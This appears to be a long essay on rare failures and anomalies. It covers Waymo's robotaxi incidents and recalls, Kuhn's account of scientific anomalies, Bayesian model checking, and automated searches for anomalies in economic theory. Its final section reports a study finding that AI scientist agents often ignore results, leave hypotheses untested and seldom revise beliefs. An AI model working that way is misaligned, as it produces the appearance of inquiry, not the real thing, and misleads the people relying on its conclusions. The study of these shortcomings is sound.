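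A tester can give a language model the same query 10,000 times but can't repeat a dangerous moment on a real street. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study automated vehicle safety, call the resulting problem the "curse of rarity", meaning that dangerous events are too rare in driving logs for a system to learn from or a company to test on.

Suppose a certain kind of near-collision happens once in a million miles and lasts five seconds. Driving ten million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour takes 1.8 billion seconds, and the ten near-collisions expected in that distance fill only 50 of them. A training algorithm that draws moments at random will hardly ever draw one of those 50 seconds. Ten examples also cover few of the combinations of road users, weather and speeds in which such a near-collision can happen.

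Testing is just as slow. By the rule of three, a company needs 300 million miles without a certain kind of crash to be 95% confident that such crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, had driven a little over 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software, so counting them together assumes that no update has made the cars worse in the situation of interest.

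### What a growing fleet runs into

Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis has grown fivefold to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. If each car drives as far as before, the failure rate per mile has to fall by 80% to keep the number of failures constant. The same arithmetic applies to encounters with unseen items.

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. As they left, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and held up some people for over three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. Entrepreneur reports these details, citing the *New York Times*.

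The cars in a fleet share their software and often their surroundings, so one event can affect many of them at once. Witherite Law Group, a law firm critical of Waymo, describes a letter from San Francisco's mayor about the fireworks and an earlier power outage in December 2025. The outage stalled Waymo cars nearly 1,600 times. Formulas that assume failures are independent badly underestimate the chance of so many stalls in one event. Those stalls also provide much less information for learning than 1,600 stalls in different places and conditions would.

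### School buses in Austin

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing and whose stop arm is out. In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the system predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

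More ordinary driving data might not have prevented this. Waymo's cars had encountered school buses before, and the fault appeared only after a software change. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs probably would not have gone off, because the car had recognized the bus well enough to stop.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17 after a news report of an incident in Atlanta. In the inquiry notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators correctly reasoned that there had probably been other cases, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all its cars between November 5 and 17. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of that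 rollout.

Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That could be true even if violations continued, since people also drive past stopped buses. The Austin school district reported five more cases in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on January 12. By then Waymo had also issued a formal recall and tested its software with the district's buses.

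A successful test before release does not rule this out. An updated car that still failed at one school bus in 1,000 would pass a test with 100 buses about 90% of the time. The later violations may also have had other causes. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo responded that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March.

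That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation. Education Week (2026) reported that cameras on the buses did this in Austin. Cities without them would have missed some cases. The period since March also includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run. To estimate the failure rate, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met, as well as how many they passed.

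### Closed freeway lanes

The same pattern followed on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had new measures in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo again restricted freeway driving, then installed software in June that was better at recognizing construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one.

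*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo changed its software again on November 6, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing incidents that had recurred after earlier fixes, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide.

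A person would describe all these cases as driving into a closed lane, but a ramp sign in Phoenix and a gap between cones near San Francisco produce quite different sensor data. Correcting one failure may help little with the other, just as the image classifiers described earlier learned to handle new masks but not new colors. The repeated incidents don't prove that the June software failed to help. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the failure rate went up or down without a count of the construction zones that the cars passed correctly.

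A Waymo car could fail even after recognizing a hazard. On faster roads, it could detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that another recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer. Officers and obstructions are both common on the road, and the difficulty came from their combination.

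### Whether emergency scenes are edge cases

To engineers, an edge case is an unusual situation that a system may not be able to handle. In a July 8, 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" and that a car that cannot handle them has a "functional insufficiency" (NHTSA, 2026).

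The letter named no company, but Waymo was clearly its main target, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Waymo declined to comment to Axios. A less reliable source, Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, attributes a reply to a company spokesperson, who said the 50,000 weekly encounters were in California alone. If the number is right, Waymo's cars must handle most of these encounters without incident, or there would be far more complaints. But encounters this frequent are hardly rare, and a success rate of 99.9% would still leave 50 failures a week.

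The disagreement is partly about what to measure frequency against. An emergency scene is rare per mile or second of driving, but a fire department sees several every day. Morrison's objection also doesn't depend on frequency alone, because any developer can predict that its cars will meet fire engines and can test with them before carrying passengers. The San Francisco fireworks take place on the same date every year. The details of a particular scene, such as where the hoses lie and which officer is directing traffic, are harder to predict and may be new each time.

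### What the crash figures include

Waymo usually responds to criticism by citing its crash record. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions in which its cars drive.

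Even if the comparison is fair, Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still fail in the ways described above. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault, so a crash rate doesn't include those violations. It also leaves out a three-hour traffic jam, or an ambulance delay that makes an injury worse elsewhere. A low average can also hide one type of situation that remains dangerous, as in the camera-trap example. The crash record still matters because, if it is accurate, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would cause more injuries overall, including in places where the cars still need to improve.

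### From a known case to a learned one

Waymo's managers knew about the problem with school buses in October 2025 and the one with construction zones in April 2026, but their cars went on making similar mistakes. An operator knows about a failure as soon as someone notices it, but the cars can repeat it until engineers change the software in a way that also works under somewhat different conditions.

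Failures are hard to notice in a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, because no one can watch all the recordings. Waymo uses a second AI system, the Critic, to search them for undesirable driving and pass the hardest cases to engineers. Such a system can find many more failures than people could, but it may miss those that its designers didn't anticipate. For example, if both systems wrongly classify a bus as blocked by a car, the second may not flag the decision to drive on. Reports from bus cameras, police officers and passengers are useful because they are less likely to contain the same errors as the software.

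Simulation provides more examples of a known case. Engineers can take one recorded event and vary the speeds, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Waymo found that replaying recordings was not enough, because the other cars in a replay don't react to the robotaxi. It now uses closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated traffic does react, and runs tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo also uses simulation to look for rare events before its cars encounter them, because it considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road.

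Simulation eases the curse of rarity much as importance sampling does for language models. It makes dangerous events common enough to study, but estimating their real frequency requires knowing how much more common the simulation has made them. Simulated miles also come from a different source than real ones, so if simulated drivers never do something that real drivers do, more simulated miles will not expose the resulting failures.

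Engineers can then retrain the system on recorded and simulated examples, or add an explicit rule. Waymo describes its remedies in filings as software updates, which could mean either. Retraining on a handful of new recordings may change little unless developers also increase the share of such examples in training, as with the rare tasks described earlier. Any update can also introduce a new fault elsewhere, as the August 2025 release did, so engineers have to rerun old tests as well as run new ones, then monitor the updated cars until they have met the situation many times.

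Until a correction works, the operator can keep the system away from the situation or have a person help. Waymo has limited freeway driving, used information about planned closures and given its remote staff more ways to assist a car that enters a construction zone. These measures can protect people sooner than retraining, but they leave the driving model unchanged. A complete ban would also stop the company from collecting real examples, so during the November suspension Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

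## How anomalies that revise theories differ from statistical outliers

A statistical outlier is a data point that is improbable or distant relative to the other data, so a program can find one from the data alone. A theoretical anomaly is a reproducible observation that conflicts with what an accepted theory predicts, so finding one also requires a prediction from the theory. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers consider whether the cause is a bad measurement, an unknown object pulling on the planet, or a mistaken theory of gravity, whereas engineers look for a fault in the car when a Waymo drives into a closed lane.

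### Kuhn's account

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of theoretical anomalies in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists in a mature field work within a paradigm, which is a solved problem they use as a model for solving others, along with the concepts, methods and instruments that go with it. In this everyday work, which Kuhn called normal science, scientists assume that the paradigm is correct. If one of them fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

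Scientists can recognize an anomaly only against the expectations that a paradigm sets. More precise expectations let them notice smaller discrepancies, but expectations can also hide a discrepancy. In the 1770s the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested a new gas with the standard method, which was to mix two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shake the mixture over water and measure what remained. Ordinary air left one volume, and chemists expected any other gas to leave more. The new gas, which was oxygen, left about one volume, so both men identified it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained. Repeating the standard test would have kept giving the same misleading result.

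Scientists shelve or absorb most of the anomalies they notice. For about sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics. Newton's theory also gave the wrong speed for sound until experiments on heat, done for another purpose, removed the discrepancy. Kuhn remarks that a scientist who examined every anomaly would seldom get significant work done. Operators face a similar problem when detectors raise too many false alarms.

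A few anomalies contribute to a crisis, in which scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and produce competing versions of it. Kuhn doubted that any general rule identifies these anomalies in advance. Some challenge a basic assumption, and others prevent scientists from doing something of practical importance, such as designing a reliable calendar. More data can also turn a curiosity into a serious problem. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and this explained why wood gets lighter when it burns. Some metals get heavier when burned, but this seemed an isolated oddity until chemists began to collect gases and use balances more often, and found many more cases. Defenders of the theory could still reply that phlogiston might have negative weight.

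Kuhn argued that a crisis ends when normal methods solve the problem, when scientists leave it for a later generation, or when a new paradigm wins acceptance. He also argued that scientists never abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it.

### Red spades and black hearts

Kuhn compared scientific discovery to a psychology experiment reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity* (Bruner and Postman, 1949). The experimenters showed 28 students five playing cards each, in flashes that lengthened from 10 milliseconds to one second. Between one and four of the five were trick cards with the wrong color, such as a red six of spades. After each flash, the student reported what they had seen, and the experimenters moved to the next card once the student had named the current one correctly twice in a row.

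Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize a trick card. They had recognized every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but they still failed to recognize about 10% of the trick cards at one second. All but one of the 28 students reported at least one trick card as a normal one. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half the students compromised on the red spades and clubs, describing them as purple, brown or black in red light. Sixteen became confused, including one who was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Others felt that something was wrong before they could say what. Six noticed that the symbols pointed the wrong way, and four of them then identified their card.

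Students recognized trick cards faster after seeing other trick cards. They needed 360 milliseconds when the first card they saw was a trick card, 230 after one earlier trick card, and 84 after two or three. Students who had seen only normal cards beforehand needed 420 milliseconds, not significantly different from 360, so practice with the equipment probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, the design could not fully separate the effect of practice from that of experience with trick cards, and Bruner and Postman don't explain how these figures fit with the overall average of 114 milliseconds.

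They interpreted the delay as resistance to the unexpected, but this is questionable. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The entry records a mixed outcome and quotes their conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities." An unbiased observer would also take longer to identify a trick card. If past experience puts the odds against a red spade at 10,000 to 1, and each glimpse makes a red spade ten times as likely relative to a black one, the observer needs four glimpses just to reach even odds.

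### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed measurably from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each assumed that the theory was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. In September 1846, Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given, and astronomers kept Newton's theory.

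Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, advances by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. Le Verrier reported an excess in 1859, and later measurements put it at 43. He again proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan and never found. In 1915 Albert Einstein's new theory of gravity, general relativity, supplied the missing advance:

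extra advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e its eccentricity (how elongated it is). The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit for Mercury, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it completes in a century.

This anomaly was present in every orbit of a planet that people had watched since antiquity, so it was neither rare nor out-of-distribution. It was too small to notice in one orbit, but it accumulated, and a longer record from the same source exposed it.

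Conversely, an extreme outlier can fit an existing theory. In 2019 an amateur astronomer discovered the comet 2I/Borisov, whose orbit has an eccentricity of about 3.4. Comets that belong to the Sun have eccentricities below 1 or very close to it, so this one had come from another star system. It was far outside the distribution of any dataset limited to the Sun's own comets. But Newton's theory describes hyperbolic orbits like this one as easily as elliptical ones.

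Classifiers can flag objects that fit no known class. Rachen (2013), in *Bayesian Classification of Astronomical Objects*, calculates how probable an object's data would be under all the known classes combined. If that probability is low enough, the method labels the object "odd" and a person inspects it. Rachen expects most exceptions to be instrument errors or defects in the catalogs, though some could be a new type of object. Even a new type need not contradict any theory of physics. The method would not flag Mercury, whose orbit Newtonian gravity could not fully explain, because Mercury fits well among the planets.

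### Correcting a curve and explaining it

The simplest way to repair the prediction for Mercury is to add a term:

position of perihelion = Newtonian prediction + 43 arcseconds × centuries elapsed

Newtonian gravity with a correction fitted to Mercury's orbit matches past observations of the planet and predicts future ones about as well as general relativity does. Testing both on Mercury data held back from the fit would not show which is better, because they differ in what they predict beyond Mercury.

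In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested a more general explanation, that gravity weakens with distance to the power of about 2.00000016 rather than the 2 in Newton's law. The change adds roughly 0.1 arcseconds of precession per orbit for every planet, so it also gives a prediction for Venus, which completes about 163 orbits a century.

| Theory | Mercury's extra advance per century | Venus's extra advance per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge |
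|---|---|---|---|
| Newton, with an added term for Mercury | 43″ | 0″ | 0.87″ at most |
| Newton, with Hall's power | 43″ | 17″ | 0.87″ at most |
| General relativity | 43″ | 8.6″ | 1.75″ |

(The symbol ″ stands for arcseconds. Newton's theory gives 0.87 if light falls as matter does, and zero if gravity doesn't affect it.)

Astronomers chose the first two corrections to fit Mercury, whereas general relativity has no number to adjust for it. The same constants that give 43 arcseconds per century for Mercury's orbit give 1.75 arcseconds for the bending of starlight near the Sun. During the 1919 solar eclipse, British expeditions measured the bending at about 1.6 and 2.0 arcseconds with their better instruments. A third instrument gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian figure, but the astronomers gave it little weight because the Sun's heat had apparently distorted the images. Later and much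 more precise measurements agree with general relativity, so the astronomers were right to treat the third result as a measurement error.

### Five points of comparison

| | Statistical outlier | Theoretical anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| What does it deviate from? | The rest of the data, or a distribution fitted to them | The prediction of an accepted theory |
| Must it be rare? | Yes, relative to those data | No, it can be present in every observation |
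| Must it recur? | No, a single point is enough | Yes, other observers must be able to find it again |
| What is the usual response? | Check for an error, then correct, remove or keep the point | Check the measurement and the calculation, look for an overlooked cause, or set the problem aside |
| What resolves it? | Learning how the point arose | A corrected calculation, a confirmed cause or a better theory |

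An observation can be both a statistical outlier and an anomaly that revises a theory. Lightman and Gingerich, in *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, mention Ernest Rutherford's discovery that alpha particles fired at atoms sometimes bounce back. In the early experiments, only about one particle in 8,000 bounced back, which made each of those a statistical outlier. But the rate was repeatable, and the accepted model, in which positive charge was spread throughout the atom, could not explain it. A single bounce could have been an accident, so the physicists needed enough data to measure a rate.

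### Updating a model and checking it

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, see a statistical counterpart to Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst assigns a prior probability to each possible value of a model's parameters θ, then uses the data y to update it:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)

Bayesian updating, which produces the posterior probability, takes the model's assumptions for granted, as normal science does with its paradigm. It shifts probability among the possibilities the analyst has listed but can't add a new one. For example, an observer who gives red spades a probability of zero will never recognize one, no matter how long the card is shown.

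More data doesn't remove this limit. Gelman and Shalizi give an approximation for the posterior after n observations, which holds under fairly general conditions:

p(θ | y) ≈ p(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

Here d(θ) measures how badly θ describes the true source, per observation, and d* is the lowest value of d(θ) among the listed θ. If a value of θ is worse than the best by 0.01 per observation, its probability relative to the best falls by a factor of about 22,000 after a thousand observations. Probability therefore concentrates on the closest description in the list, even if that description is wrong.

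For example, Mercury's perihelion advances about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Venus causes about 277 arcseconds of the advance per century, so a Venus about 15% heavier would account for the excess. An analyst who assumed Newton's theory and fitted the mass of Venus to Mercury's orbit alone would become more certain of the wrong mass as observations accumulated. Data on Earth's motion would reveal the mistake, because a heavier Venus would also pull harder on Earth.

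To find faults in the model itself, Gelman and Shalizi recommend model checking. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate new datasets, y_rep, and compares them with the real one. For any summary T of the data, the check calculates

Pr(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y)

A very small probability means that the model would seldom produce data as extreme as the real data in that respect.

The choice of T can determine whether an analyst finds an outlier or an anomaly. Suppose astronomers fix the planets' masses from other evidence, then measure Mercury's perihelion once a year for a century, with random errors of about 20 arcseconds. They subtract the Newtonian prediction from each measurement. If T is the largest remaining error, it will typically be about 62 arcseconds. Simulations without any anomaly would exceed that about 18% of the time, so no single measurement looks unusual. If T is the overall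 drift, the simulations typically give about 7 arcseconds a century in either direction. The real drift of 43 is six times as large, and chance would produce a drift that large in fewer than one in a billion simulations, so the measurements together contradict the model.

Gelman and Shalizi found a similar pattern in their work on American elections. Their first model gave the probability of a Republican vote as a function of a_s + bx, where x is a voter's income, a_s is a starting level for state s and b is the effect of income, the same in every state. Graphs of the data showed that the effect varied by state, so they replaced b with b_s, a separate value for each state. This change, unlike removing unusual voters from the data, let them see that rich and poor voters differ much more in how they vote in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

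They add that with enough data, an analyst could reject any current social science model, because all of them are false. Checking a model is still useful because it shows how the model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions. They also limit the comparison with Kuhn, who would probably have classed most changes to a statistical model as puzzle-solving within one paradigm. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) questions the distinction by recasting normal science as a form of testing. She argues that this supports Kuhn's view of what makes a field scientific but counts against his view of revolutions.

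Gelman and Shalizi disagree with Kuhn about Mercury's orbit. They list it among the difficulties that made it clear, even before relativity, that something in Newtonian physics would have to change. Kuhn writes that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of Mercury and that the discrepancy played no part in creating the crisis. Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan fits Kuhn's account better, at least for the early decades. But Gelman and Shalizi's broader claim doesn't depend on this example. Physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics can't both be exactly right, but they still use both because they have no accepted replacement. Scientists can therefore recognize that a theory is flawed without abandoning it.

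### When keeping the theory is reasonable

A theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how well the instruments work. When a prediction fails, scientists can therefore blame one of those assumptions and keep the theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when this is reasonable. As Gelman and Shalizi summarize him, he distinguished progressive research programs from degenerating ones, in which the added assumptions only protect the theory from the data. For Lakatos, a progressive change had to make new predictions, and observers had to confirm at least some of them.

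By this standard, Neptune was a progressive addition to Newton's theory, because Le Verrier predicted where it would be and Galle found it there. The 43-arcsecond term yields no predictions beyond the motion it was designed to fit. Vulcan is harder to classify, because Le Verrier's idea was testable and, in 1859, sensible. He used the same reasoning that had just succeeded with Uranus, and the idea became less reasonable only as searches failed.

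Lakatos's standard therefore works better in hindsight than as a rule for when to abandon a theory. Astronomers could not have told from the length of the wait whether an anomaly would require a new theory. They waited 60 years for an explanation of the Moon's perigee and were right to keep Newton's theory, but the explanation of Mercury's perihelion, which took 56 years, required a new one.

### Anomalies that people recognize afterward

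Kuhn wrote that discovery begins when scientists become aware of an anomaly, but Lightman and Gingerich argue that scientists recognize some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. Until then, scientists ignore the anomalous facts or accept them as givens.

One of their examples is the equality of two kinds of mass. Inertial mass measures how strongly a body resists a change in its motion, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Because they are equal, gold and wood fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Newton's theory did not require this equality. Newton tested it by filling two identical wooden boxes with equal weights of gold and wood, hanging them on 11-foot threads and watching them swing together. In the late nineteenth century, Loránd Eötvös showed that different materials fall at the same rate to within a few parts in a billion. The data kept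 improving, but physicists saw no problem until Einstein made the equality a foundation of general relativity.

Geologists also missed the significance of an anomaly. Anyone with a map of the Atlantic in the early seventeenth century could have noticed that the coastlines of South America and Africa fit together. Most geologists regarded the fit as a curiosity until the late 1960s, when plate tectonics explained how continents could move.

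Lightman and Gingerich attribute such delays partly to the difficulty of picking out one important fact among many, and partly to scientists' reluctance to work on problems they have no idea how to solve. But their examples come mostly from theories that succeeded. Coincidences that never led to a new theory are harder to find in the historical record, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often an ignored coincidence is important. Their definition of an anomaly is also broader than the one used here, since it includes facts that a theory fails to explain but doesn't contradict. Newton assumed that the two masses were equal without explaining why, and his predictions matched the data on falling bodies.

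## Whether learned models find and act on anomalies in theories

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais set out to construct a theoretical anomaly. The standard account of risky choice was expected utility theory, in which a person gives each payoff z a value u(z) and chooses the lottery with the highest average value, Σ_j p_j u(z_j), where p_j is the probability of payoff z_j. Allais suspected that people don't choose this way, and he designed two choices to expose the difference. A later version uses dollars:

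| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice A | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice B | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Allais expected people to take the certain million in choice A and the chance of $5 million in choice B, and later experiments confirmed that some do. No values of u fit both choices, because with payoffs in millions, the first requires 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) and the second requires the reverse. Each choice is ordinary by itself, so a program that looks for statistical outliers would flag neither. Someone has to compare the pair with the theory to see the conflict.

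### Searching for cases that a theory cannot fit

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, automate this kind of work, with a predictive model in place of Allais's intuition about what people will choose. They define an anomaly as a set of cases that the theory can't fit, although it can fit any smaller part of the set. Their first procedure works as follows:

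1. Researchers train a model f̂ on real data to predict an outcome, such as the share of people who choose each lottery.
2. They write the theory as a set F of all the functions it allows. Expected utility theory allows one function for every possible u.
3. One algorithm proposes a few cases, and another finds the function in F that comes closest to the model's predictions for them.
4. The first algorithm adjusts the cases to increase the remaining error, the second fits a function again, and the two steps repeat.
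5. If the error stays above zero, the cases are an anomaly. The search starts with single cases and moves to larger sets if it finds none.

In symbols, the search looks for cases x₁ to x_n that solve

max over x₁…x_n of [ min over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), f̂(x_i)) ]

where ℓ is zero only when the two predictions agree. Researchers use a similar search to find small changes to a picture that fool an image classifier. Here the theory takes the classifier's place.

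The second procedure uses the fact that a theory may treat two different cases as equivalent. It starts with one case and changes it step by step, in directions that change the model's prediction but not the predictions of the allowed functions. The original and altered cases then form an anomaly like Allais's pair.

Both procedures can report the model's errors as anomalies. Mullainathan and Rambachan prove a limit on this problem for the first procedure, but the limit depends on the model's largest error on any case, not on its average error. A network with a low average error may extrapolate badly to unusual lotteries, and a search for disagreement with the theory can select those lotteries. Researchers therefore have to test each result on people.

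### Old and new violations of expected utility theory

Mullainathan and Rambachan first tried the search on choices simulated with prospect theory, a later account in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Economists have studied the theory's consequences for decades, so they know many of the anomalies the search should find.

They then used Choices13K, a public dataset of over a million decisions by 14,711 online workers. They trained a small neural network on 8,831 pairs of lotteries and tested it on 1,000 others. Its predictions of the share of people choosing a lottery were typically off by about 12 percentage points. The table shows the anomalies the search found among lotteries with two possible payoffs. The simulated column combines three versions of the simulated person.

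| Kind of violation | Simulated choices | Network trained on real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated consequence effect | 129 | 36 |
| Reverse dominated consequence effect | 46 | 20 |
| Strict dominance effect | 46 | 72 |
| Choosing a plainly worse lottery | 83 | 753 |
| Other | 5 | 0 |

The dominated consequence effect includes a well-known anomaly, the common ratio effect. Some people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so expected utility theory predicts that anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first choice will also prefer it in the second.

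As far as Mullainathan and Rambachan know, nobody had described the reverse dominated consequence effect or the strict dominance effect before. In one example of strict dominance, the simulated person preferred a nearly certain $7.17 to a lottery that paid $8.98 with probability 78% and $6.71 otherwise. In a second pair of options, the safer option had a 55% chance of paying $8.04 instead of $7.17, and the lottery's chance of paying $8.98 fell to 51%. The person now chose the lottery, even though it had become worse and the safer option had improved.

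Most of the anomalies from real data were choices of a plainly worse lottery. These choices were common in the training data, occurring in 14% of the lottery pairs in Choices13K, so the network didn't have to learn them from a few examples.

Mullainathan and Rambachan then tested 60 of the new pairs on people, half with two-payoff lotteries and half with three-payoff lotteries. They divided the pairs among four surveys, each with about 260 participants, and paid a bonus based on a randomly selected choice. People violated the theory 11.4% of the time on dominated consequence pairs and 7.2% on three-payoff pairs. On some pairs the rate exceeded 15%. Other researchers' experiments with real money have found violation rates of about 16% for both the Allais paradox and the common ratio effect.

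Random mistakes could produce similar figures. Someone who follows the theory but picks the wrong lottery 10% of the time would show the predicted violation on up to 9% of pairs, by making a mistake on one choice and not on the other. Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated the error rate needed to explain the results. The median was 8.1% for dominated consequence pairs, 13.7% for strict dominance pairs and 6.1% for three-payoff pairs, though a few pairs required nearly 20%. The new anomalies are therefore good candidates for further experiments, but an economist could still keep expected utility theory and allow for error.

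The procedure also leaves much of the work to people. They have to state the theory precisely enough to define F, and they choose what the network learns from. A network that receives only payoffs and probabilities can't discover that rewording a lottery changes people's choices. Mullainathan and Rambachan sorted the anomalies into categories themselves, and the search doesn't propose a new theory to explain them.

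### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked whether a model trained only to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the planets' later positions.

They then trained it briefly on a new task, which was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of that force as

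F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A model whose knowledge of orbits was based on this law should need only a few examples to predict forces well, but this one predicted them poorly. The researchers also used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. The formulas it found for the model's predictions looked nothing like Newton's and differed between samples of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of one general law.

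This conclusion may be too strong, because a model can continue an ellipse from a planet's earlier positions without calculating any force. Kepler's laws described planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them. The training task therefore did little to encourage a representation of force, and a different task might have done more. The extra training could also have failed for a reason such as too few examples, even if the network already contained the relevant quantities in some other form. Symbolic regression can also return very different formulas for slightly different numbers, so the variety of formulas may exaggerate how inconsistent the predictions are.

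The experiment does show that accurate orbit predictions are not enough evidence that a model has learned the law of gravity. Astronomers noticed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit because Newton's law gave one definite prediction for it. A flexible model trained on Mercury's past positions would probably include the extra 43 arcseconds per century in its forecast, and its small errors would give nobody a reason to question Newton.

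### How agents respond to contrary evidence

Language models are trained on text about Newton's law and most other established theories. An agent is a language model that can also run software, read the results and decide what to do next, so it can compare a theory with new data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents use evidence in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required it to test hypotheses, for example by identifying the ions in a solution from a limited sample.

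The researchers labeled each step of a run as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, a change of belief or a commitment to a conclusion. They then traced which steps depended on which earlier ones and counted how often certain patterns appeared.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
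| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all runs, so it isn't the chance that an agent will change its mind when evidence refutes a belief. The other 74% includes runs in which every test agreed with the agent's first hypothesis, leaving nothing to revise, as well as runs in which the agent ignored a clear refutation. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of runs on procedural tasks and 60% of runs on hypothesis tests, where evidence mattered more.

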